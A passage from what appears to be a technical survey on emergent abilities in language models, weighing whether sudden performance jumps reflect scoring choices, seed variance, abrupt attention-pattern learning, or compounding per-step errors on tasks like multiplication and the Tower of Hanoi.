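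Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent tasks that Jason Wei had labelled by hand. In that list, emergence appeared under 4 of the 39 measures, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 percent of cases. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each measure. If these two were the preferred measures for 90 percent of tasks, they would account for about 90 percent of the jumps even if the choice of measure had no effect. Comparing measures on the same task avoids this problem, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways.

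They also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million), and a few will look like jumps by accident. Chance is a less convincing explanation when a jump recurs. Wei and colleagues found that performance on the same arithmetic benchmark rose sharply in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and in LaMDA, a Google model family, at 68 billion.

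The hand-labelled tasks also give some evidence about length. Wei and colleagues sorted them by topic and were surprised that relatively few arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent. The shares were highest for analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Many tasks involving code or several steps were still flat, with no model scoring above chance. That would fit the product formula, since longer answers push the rise toward larger models. But long answers can't easily explain jumps on topics like truthfulness, where the model often only has to choose an option.

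### Multiple choice and the Brier score

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that emergence appeared most often under multiple-choice grade, a measure that doesn't depend on output length because the model makes a single choice. They attribute these cases to a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general form, in which the model has a continuous hidden score and the benchmark reports 1 if that score is above a cutoff and 0 if it is below.

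A threshold makes the score on a single question jump. On a test with many questions, the average rises gradually if the questions cross their thresholds at different model sizes. A steep rise requires many questions to cross at about the same size, which can happen when a model barely prefers one option to another. Suppose that, on a set of two-option questions, a model's log-odds for the right option follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The model gets half of the questions right. If the mean rises to 0.1, it gets 84 percent right, although its typical probability for the right option rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

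To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to re-score LaMDA's outputs on tasks where its scores had jumped under multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared. The test covered only four tasks, and Berti and colleagues say that LaMDA's score on one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, had not jumped even under multiple-choice grade.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute what the smooth Brier curves mean, because a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses, without learning anything about the questions. The table below extends their example to show both sides of the argument. It assumes four options that are equally often correct, and it sums the squared errors over all four, as Du and colleagues do.

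| Probabilities the model gives | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score (best: 0) | Average probability of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for A, 0 for the rest | 25% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 for A, 0.1 for each of the rest | 25% | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 for each option | 25% (guessing) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 for the right option, 0.2 for each of the rest | 100% | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The first three models are only guessing, yet the Brier score halves from the first to the third. For this reason, Du and colleagues treat 0.75 as the score of a random guesser and don't count improvements while the score is still above it. The last row supports Schaeffer and colleagues, because a modest gain in probability raises the grade from 25 to 100 percent.

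Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks and conclude that only the largest model beat random guessing. Their baselines depend on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, though for the tasks with two options, the baseline of 0.25 follows from the original paper's description of the score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* observes that this moves the dispute from whether a measure is continuous to how to interpret it against a baseline. If Du and colleagues are right, the smooth part of LaMDA's curves shows smaller models becoming less overconfident. We still couldn't conclude that the ability arrived abruptly, because a single model above the baseline can't show how steeply the scores rose past it.

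Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, repeated the re-scoring with 56 models. They adjusted the Brier score so that it depends only on the probability a model gives the right option. Under this score, performance on a set of Persian questions improved smoothly, but performance on BIG-Bench arithmetic and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, still rose sharply. The adjustment doesn't fully answer Du and colleagues' objection, since a model that always gives option A all the probability still does worse than one that spreads its probability evenly (an average squared error of 0.75 against 0.56).

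Wu and Lo think the flat stretch before the rise comes from two trends that cancel out. They sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the smaller models did on them. As model size increased, performance on hard questions got worse and then better, while performance on easy ones improved, got worse and then improved again. One hard question was which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.18, but gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't" in the question.

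Part of this pattern could come from the sorting. If mid-sized models share arbitrary preferences, the questions they happen to get right will end up in the easy group and the others in the hard group. But the later improvement on both groups comes from larger models, whose results were not used in the sorting.

### Partial-credit scores that jump anyway

Some jumps still appear when the measure is changed. Wei and colleagues looked for such cases a year before the mirage paper, using six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped. Three of these required the model to write an answer: arithmetic with a modified rule, unscrambling words and converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). Loss was already improving among the smaller models, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but the loss curves also bent at the size where the error rate dropped.

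Wei later pointed to the IPA task, where the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. This is a more serious problem for the mirage account than any example based on exact match, because the account depends on loss falling smoothly. Under a single power law, loss plotted against the logarithm of model size falls more and more slowly, so a fall that speeds up partway needs another explanation. However, this is one task in one model family, and Wei describes the loss for modified arithmetic as slightly smoother.

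Wei and colleagues also re-scored three writing tasks with every measure BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for words and phrases that match a reference text. Performance rose sharply at the same model size under all of them. Berti and colleagues include French-to-English translation among the tasks where performance jumps even with partial credit.

One possible reply is that scores can change sharply even when a measure gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated one version of ROUGE and found that it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. BLEU has a similar property because it combines matches of one, two, three and four consecutive words. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, BLEU is roughly p to the power 2.5. The BLEU and ROUGE results are therefore weaker evidence than they look.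 This reply doesn't explain the kink in the loss, which involves no matching of phrases.

Loss can also mislead by improving when a model is no better at choosing the right answer. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss fell with size on both the right and wrong options. The two losses diverged only at the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Du and colleagues raise the same objection to Xia and colleagues, who had found smooth progress on almost all BIG-Bench tasks by tracking the right option. A model that assigns more probability to every listed option may have learned only what an answer looks like.

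### Making image models jump

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to produce jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly.

In two other experiments, networks classified handwritten characters or digits. Accuracy on single images rose in an ordinary way with network size. When a network got credit only for correctly classifying every image in a set of up to five characters or ten digits, the curve looked like a published example of emergence.

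These experiments show that a harsh measure can create an apparent jump, though not that it did so in any particular language model. They also complicate the multiple-choice explanation, because the smooth curves in the classification experiments plot plain accuracy, which gives 1 or 0 for each image and is about as discontinuous as multiple-choice grade. Stanford HAI's article says emergence is absent in vision because researchers there avoid the harsh measures used for language, but the jump in these two experiments appeared only when several answers had to be right at once. An all-or-nothing score on each question is evidently not enough to produce a jump on the whole test.

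### How a smooth score can hide a jump

Re-scoring the same answers can show that a jump in a score need not be a jump in the outputs. It can't show that nothing underneath changed abruptly, because averages can hide sudden changes. For example, four models of increasing size might add numbers whose sums have four digits. The smallest model always gets only the last digit right, the next gets the last two, the next the last three, and the largest all four. The average share of correct digits rises evenly from 25% to 100%, even though each of the first three digits switches from always wrong to always right between one model and the next.

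| Model | Edit distance | Exact match | Exact match predicted from average per-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 3 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Second | 2 | 0% | 6% |
| Third | 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Largest | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Edit distance improves in a straight line, even though each digit goes from always wrong to always right in a single step. Scoring each digit separately would reveal this, as would comparing exact match with the product formula's prediction. The version of the mirage paper published at NeurIPS is slightly more careful on this point than the preprint. One caption in the preprint says that the choice of measure creates emergent abilities, "not fundamental changes in model family behavior". In the published version, the caption ends with the weaker claim that the choice of measure can explain the observations without such changes, but its heading still makes the stronger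 claim.

Besides a continuous score, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the solved examples and looking inside the model for changes that come before the visible jump. Some jumps also show up in continuous measures. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and across model sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

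## Sharp gains on answers only one token long

If the right answer is a single token and the measure is the probability that the model gives it, neither answer length nor exact-match scoring can cause a jump. A sudden rise in that probability would contradict the mirage account's premise that per-token error falls smoothly. It would still be true that smooth per-token gains can produce sharp gains on long answers scored by exact match.

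Probability can also exaggerate a change, because it is an S-shaped function of the log-odds. If a model's log-odds for the right token rise steadily from −4 to 4, the probability rises from 2 to 98 percent, and most of that rise (from 12 to 88 percent) happens as the log-odds go from −2 to 2. A jump is more convincing if it also appears in the loss, or if someone can show what changed inside the model.

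### Repeating a string

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for both kinds of evidence in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 1,000 steps for most of training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The runs differed in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values.

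In the main task, a model reads a string of numbers, then the same string without its last token, and has to predict that token. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Those checkpoints are 0.7 percent of the training run apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the rise was fast but not necessarily instantaneous. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task, but all twenty runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters did. The timing of the jump varied by seed, and it came earlier on average in larger models.

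The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much information the head takes from each earlier token.

Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that solved the task with the one just before it. In the later checkpoint, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the place in the first string that the model needed to copy. In the earlier one, both heads spread their attention almost evenly. The researchers then ran the earlier checkpoint with attention patterns from the later one, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference in probability. This suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already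 do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right places.

They found similar jumps on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people was receiving something.

The Pythia results are probabilities, but a separate experiment shows the same pattern in the loss. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit depended on whether three particular random bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on individual output bits stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different bits. If the log-odds had been rising steadily from zero, the loss would have started to fall immediately. When the researchers pushed every attention head toward the correct bits from the start, the long flat stretch disappeared and the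 model learned almost at once.

Earlier work on induction heads, which find a previous occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, supports the same conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as models became much better at using earlier context. The total loss showed only a small bump. Changing the architecture so that a single layer could find and copy text in this way gave one-layer models an ability they otherwise never acquired.

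A model's output can jump even when the changes inside it are gradual. The same survey cites controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads gradually became induction heads and their combined effect produced a sharp transition. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models slowly built up useful internal features while performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Even a continuous measure of the output can miss this gradual progress.

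### Runs that learn and runs that don't

Developers usually train one large model of each size, so a published curve may depend on luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to measure how much luck matters. On a counting task, with the same data and settings, performance jumped suddenly with model size under one random seed and rose in nearly a straight line under another.

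They attribute this to training runs that, at many model sizes, either learn a task or fail at it, with few in between. Suppose every run scores 0 or 100, and the share of runs that learn is 10, 35, 65 and 90 percent at four increasing sizes. The average score then rises from 10 to 35, 65 and 90, while the most common score is 0 at the first two sizes and 100 at the last two. Someone who trained one model per size would see a single jump from 0 to 100 about 71 percent of the time, even though the chance of learning rises gradually.

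Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in addition. They trained 200 models of each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. As the models grew, the most common accuracy leapt while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20 percent accuracy also rose gradually, with one exception. At a depth of three layers, or a width of two attention heads per layer, a group of highly successful runs appeared abruptly. The researchers take this as the minimum capacity for the task, and it came well before most runs succeeded. (With 200 runs, they could easily have missed a success rate below 1 percent at the smaller sizes.)

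Addition is a poor test of single-token jumps, because the product formula already predicts a sharp jump for a 40-digit sum scored by exact match. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the highest loss on any one token of each answer, and the runs still fell into two groups. This measure is continuous, but it still depends on length, because a longer answer has more tokens that could have a high loss.

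Their experiment on the MMLU exam is more relevant because each answer is a single letter. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most runs scored near zero because they didn't reply with a valid option. At 10 percent, some runs stayed near zero and others scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When the share of exam questions was above 20 percent, every run scored around 25 percent or higher. The two groups at 10 percent also appeared in the loss, whereas the ordinary training loss varied smoothly from seed to seed. But the groups differed mostly in their ability to answer in the right format, which is a modest breakthrough.

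Averaging over seeds doesn't always remove a jump. On a grammar task where small models had to turn statements into questions, average accuracy went from near zero to about 80 percent when the share of helpful sentences in the training data reached 10 percent. At that share, some runs scored near zero and most of the others scored between 80 and 100 percent. The average jumped because the chance that a run learned the rule rose steeply.

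Seeds may also matter less than these experiments suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work by van der Wal and colleagues (2025) in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, although a few runs differed substantially.

### A threshold in the loss

Two years before the Pythia experiments, Du and colleagues plotted larger models' test scores against training loss instead of model size and found flat stretches. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores.

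On eight of the test sets, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these were multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval, and two were English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. The math results don't tell us much about single tokens, because the model writes out its reasoning and gets credit only for the right final number. On the two exams, however, the average probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until the same point. (The dispute over Brier scores doesn't affect this measure.)

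Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, rose from the start. This suggests that the flat stretch on the exams didn't happen because the models hadn't learned to answer multiple-choice questions, as was the case in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while the exams require outside knowledge. The flat stretch might also come from opposite trends on easy and hard questions, which Wu and Lo found can cancel out.

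After the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so Du and colleagues' curves bend rather than jump. Still, nobody could have predicted the bend by extrapolating the flat part. A threshold in loss also explains why a small model can have an ability that a larger one lacks, if the small one trained for longer. The figure of 2.2 has no general meaning, though, because loss values depend on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

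### Smooth totals made of small jumps

If models learn abruptly, why does their total loss fall so smoothly? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta. Some are useful far more often than others, and a model learns the most useful ones first. The kth skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. On those tokens, learning it lowers the loss from b to a. After n skills, the average loss is approximately

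L = a + c(b − a)n^(−α)

where c is another constant. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the loss follows a power law in size, as researchers observe.

With α = 1, a model that has learned 10 skills has 5.8 percent of the removable loss left. This falls to 0.6 percent after 100 skills and about 0.06 percent after 1,000. The hundredth skill alone removes only 0.006 percent, so learning it would not noticeably change the total loss, no matter how suddenly the loss fell on the tokens that depend on that skill.

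Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that this can happen. It combined 500 small problems, each with a one-bit answer, and some were much more common than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then fell sharply, while the total loss fell roughly as a power law.

The evidence from real text is less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Loss on some tokens fell at a single model size, but loss on most fell at several sizes. That could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, or that learning is gradual. They acknowledge that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also had only one run per size, so some of the single drops could be due to differences between seeds. The steps that Wang and colleagues later found in individual tokens during training make the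 quanta model more plausible, but other theories also fit the smooth totals. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), the same kind of power law arises when a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quanta model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training.

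Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt learning hidden in the loss on individual tokens. They trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the answer's digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups largely matched positions in the sum (thousands, hundreds and so on). No group isolated the skill of carrying a one, and at most 51 percent of the digits in any group involved a carry.

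They then split each change in loss by the directions in which training had moved the model's parameters. When they regrouped the digits using one direction at a time, 97 percent of the digits in one group involved a carry. In 35.5 percent of the new groups, the main acceleration came after the total loss had leveled off, compared with none of the groups based on the ordinary loss. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had similar hidden changes linked to points of grammar.

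This is good evidence that a smooth curve can hide several kinds of learning that happen at different times. It is weaker evidence that each kind was sudden, because the test for a breakthrough finds where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The loss on the digits themselves also stayed fairly smooth, so someone who looked only at the model's answers wouldn't have seen a jump.

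### Training time, model size and length

The clearest jumps in these experiments happen during training, whereas the original dispute was about model size. In the Pythia runs, size had a more gradual effect, and larger models learned earlier and failed less often. A sudden change during training can still make a scaling curve jump if training ends just before a smaller model would have learned the task and just after a larger one has learned it. Averaging over seeds would smooth out some of this jump. Averaging over prompts would smooth it further, since the timing varied even between examples of the same task, as Baherwani and colleagues found.

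They acknowledge that their Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters and that their tasks were elementary. Du and colleagues' models were much larger, but their performance curves changed slope instead of jumping. It is still an open question whether frontier models abruptly acquire abilities such as planning a long proof.

Long answers are only one source of steep curves. Others are abruptly learned attention patterns, thresholds in the loss and differences between seeds, and these can combine with answer length. If a new attention pattern raises per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.95, success rises from 50 to 95 percent on a one-token answer and from 0.1 to 60 percent on a ten-token answer. The attention pattern caused both jumps, although the longer answer hides the model's earlier partial ability.

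The length of the input can also matter. Baherwani and colleagues trained models to predict rows of colored cells, where each new cell depended on only three neighboring cells in the row before. Longer rows gave the models more text to search for those three cells, and the models went longer without progress. Models trained on rows of 512 cells had learned nothing after 10,000 training steps. When the researchers steered the attention heads toward the right cells, the period without progress shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

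## How accuracy falls as the same task is made longer

A direct way to test the product formula is to keep the model fixed and lengthen the task. If step accuracy is constant, doubling the length squares the success rate, so a 90 percent success rate falls to 81 percent after one doubling and about 66 percent after two. Mechanical tasks such as multiplication suit this test because researchers can make them any length and check every step with a program. Two widely discussed papers used such tasks to argue that language models lack an ability. A later paper traced the same failures to small errors that add up.

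### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models on multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing the numbers from a list that give the highest sum without any two being next to each other in the list. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 55 percent and GPT-4 scored 59 percent.

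Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to test whether the models only lacked training on the task. GPT-3 became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but still failed at larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions gave the same result, and so did training for far longer, which cost $90,000 for two models. The researchers conclude that the models match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning the procedure.

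Dziri and colleagues also checked the written working. Steps calculated correctly from wrong inputs usually outnumbered steps calculated wrongly from correct inputs. They infer that models can do single steps but can't combine them. However, compounding errors alone would produce much the same pattern, because one early slip spoils every later result that depends on it. Better evidence for their view comes from multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a problem size missing from the model's training. Of the model's correct answers, 82.3 percent came with at least one error in the working, so it evidently wasn't getting these answers from the procedure it wrote down.

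The multiplication results also show how partial credit can mislead. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the product's first digit depends largely on their leading digits. Models learned both shortcuts, so a score that counts correct digits could rise even if the models got no better at multiplication.

Dziri and colleagues prove that errors accumulate exponentially under certain assumptions. In one version of the proof, a wrong intermediate result can lead back to the right one with probability at most c. If ε is the error rate per step, the bound on success levels off at c/(c + ε), as in Miranda's chain with recovery. They expect c to be tiny because they consider only lucky recoveries. A model that checked its own working could recover much more often.

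These experiments don't show whether accuracy falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that accuracy falls with the size of the whole calculation, which is different from the number of tokens. Multiplying two five-digit numbers instead of two three-digit numbers lengthens the product from at most six digits to at most ten, but raises the number of single-digit multiplications from 9 to 25.

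### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could use up to 64,000 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place.

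Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking mode on, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy was close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a "complete accuracy collapse". Near the point of failure, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm hardly changed where they failed.

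The drop looks abrupt partly because accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If each move had a 99 percent chance of being correct, the success rate would be 73 percent for five disks, 28 percent for seven and 0.6 percent for nine.

But a constant accuracy per move doesn't fit the results either. On eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 50, which implies an error rate of about 2 percent per move. At that rate, a model would solve the 31-move puzzle only about half the time, yet Claude almost always solved it. Claude also failed before move 50 in some twelve-disk puzzles, even though it got past move 100 with ten disks. The error rate therefore seems to depend on the puzzle's size as well as the number of moves made so far.

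The number of moves is also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle takes only 11 moves with three pairs, but Claude failed it, usually going wrong around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare in the training data.

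The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Lawsen credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. It makes three main objections:

- Long answers may run into output limits, and models sometimes stop on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the original paper marked models wrong for failing to solve it.
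- When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen had run only a few trials.

The River Crossing objection is right, and the revised version of the Apple paper drops those cases. The output limit is a weaker explanation. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, an eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, and a twelve-disk solution would still fit within 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early of their own accord. Stopping early can't explain illegal moves a fifth of the way through an answer. The program shows that a model can produce the algorithm, but not that it can carry out 255 moves without an error.

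Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out random sampling as the cause. They ran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, and it still failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18.2 percent of the time with sampling. The greedy result is weak evidence because the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so greedy decoding can only score 0 or 100 percent at each size.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. This is evidence against output limits as the main cause, but not against compounding, because the model still had to make 255 correct moves in total. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large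 Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that no answer was cut off in tests of up to eight disks with 30,000 tokens available. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The failures at eight disks were real, but they don't show that the models couldn't reason, because a model that understood the algorithm but occasionally made mistakes would fail too.

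### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, provide much more data. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each combination of model, task and length. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one value and adding another
- the neighbor-free sum that Dziri and colleagues had used
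- writing the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
- binary addition
- multiplying 7869 by numbers of increasing length

For the Tower of Hanoi, the disk labels were shuffled so that a memorized solution would be useless, and the model was given a rule for finding each move. No task allowed partial credit.

If every output token had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall exponentially from the start. Raju and Netrapalli found that this fits their data poorly, because accuracy typically stayed near 100 percent on short tasks and then fell as tasks got longer. They also argue that errors within an answer are related because the same slightly wrong parameters affect every step. The product formula can still hold when errors are related, but the data rule out a step accuracy that stays the same at every length.

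Each step of an addition requires only two digits and a carry, so the model should ignore everything else. Raju and Netrapalli's explanation supposes that its attention lets in a little information from irrelevant tokens. Because the tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits, the resulting errors tend to add up instead of cancelling out. The total error then grows in proportion to the task's length, c.

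A small total error does no harm, because the model has to output a definite token and still picks the right digit. Picking the right digit also stops the error from carrying over into the next step. Once the error exceeds a threshold τ, the model picks a wrong token.

To turn this into a formula, they describe the largest error in an answer by its size in q directions, which roughly correspond to the plausible wrong tokens. In each direction, the error follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σc. Accuracy is the probability that the total error stays below the threshold:

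a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r = qσ²/τ² measures the noise. The function γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1) e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. Equivalently, a is the probability that the squares of q independent standard normal variables add up to less than q/(rc²).

With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares this formula with an exponential that has the same value at c = 100.

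| Length c | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Matched exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 800 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

The new formula is higher at short lengths, lower at intermediate ones and higher again beyond about 1,000. To see why, let x = q/(2rc²), which becomes small as c grows. Between 0 and a small x, e^(−t) is close to 1, so γ(q/2, x) is close to x^(q/2) divided by q/2. Therefore

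a ≈ x^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1)

Since x is proportional to 1/c², accuracy eventually falls as c^(−q). This is a power law, which falls more slowly than any exponential in the long run. With q = 2, doubling the length of a very long task divides accuracy by about four, as in the last rows of the table.

The exponent in the paper's main text is twice as large as it should be. If the standard deviation grows as c^α, accuracy falls as c^(−2αq) according to the main text, which is c^(−2q) for α = 1. The expansion in the paper's appendix gives c^(−αq), which agrees with the derivation above. The error doesn't affect the fitted curves.

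Those curves matched the results well in nearly every case. On the fitted curves for the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy falls to 50 percent at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Gemini Flash and 130 for Gemini Pro. These lengths depend on the prompt as well as the model. DeepSeek's curve, extended to 255 moves, gives an accuracy of about 0.2 percent, far below the 18.2 percent that Shojaee and colleagues measured on the standard puzzle. Familiarity with the standard version may explain some of this gap, though the instructions also differed.

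The formula failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. In a new prompt, they avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, add them in pairs and handle the carries. With this prompt, Gemini Pro's results followed the formula.

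They also used their explanation to reduce errors. If a model confuses similar tokens, labeling each digit with its position should help. They had Gemini Flash rewrite the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, so that the digit in the hundreds place, for example, became the coefficient of x². The noise parameter r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. By the fitted curves, the length at which Flash got half the answers right rose from about 8 digits to about 17, compared with about 12 for Gemini Pro using the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also changed the method of multiplication and told the model to check two error-prone steps carefully, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

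The good fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the explanation. Raju and Netrapalli measured answers and didn't look at attention inside the models. The fit is equally good if the small errors are assumed to be unrelated and partly cancel out (α = ½). They prefer α = 1 because it makes q easier to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. But on repeated multiplication and addition, q was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although both were choosing among the same possible numbers. All three models could also check their work before answering, and successful checking on short tasks might produce a plateau.

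### How fast accuracy falls on very long tasks

A competing formula predicts the opposite for very long tasks. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, suppose that the error rate per step rises steadily, from ε₀ at the start by an amount g with each step. The chance of m correct steps is then at most

e^(−mε₀ − g·m(m + 1)/2)

Because of the m² term, accuracy falls faster than an exponential. In one of their tests, models had to find a series of operations that turns one arrangement of items into another. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78 percent when the shortest solution had 10 operations, 34 percent at 30, and below 10 percent beyond 50. An exponential that matched the 78 percent at 10 operations would give 47 percent at 30 and 29 percent at 50. With g set to 0.001, as Guo and colleagues do, their formula gives 35 and 11 percent. They estimated g from accuracy curves like this one,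 so the agreement is not an independent test of the formula.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula does worse here. Its curve through GPT-4o's first two figures gives about 20 percent at 50 operations. But Guo and colleagues' task requires searching for the solution, while Raju and Netrapalli mostly tested procedures that a model only had to carry out. GPT-4o also isn't a reasoning model. Each formula could be right for different tasks.

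Very long tasks would best distinguish the two formulas, but successes there are so rare that measuring the success rate takes many attempts. At c = 800 in the earlier table, 200 attempts would yield about three successes under Raju and Netrapalli's formula and five under the exponential, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So most of the usable evidence comes from the plateau and the first part of the fall in accuracy.

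### What counts as a threshold

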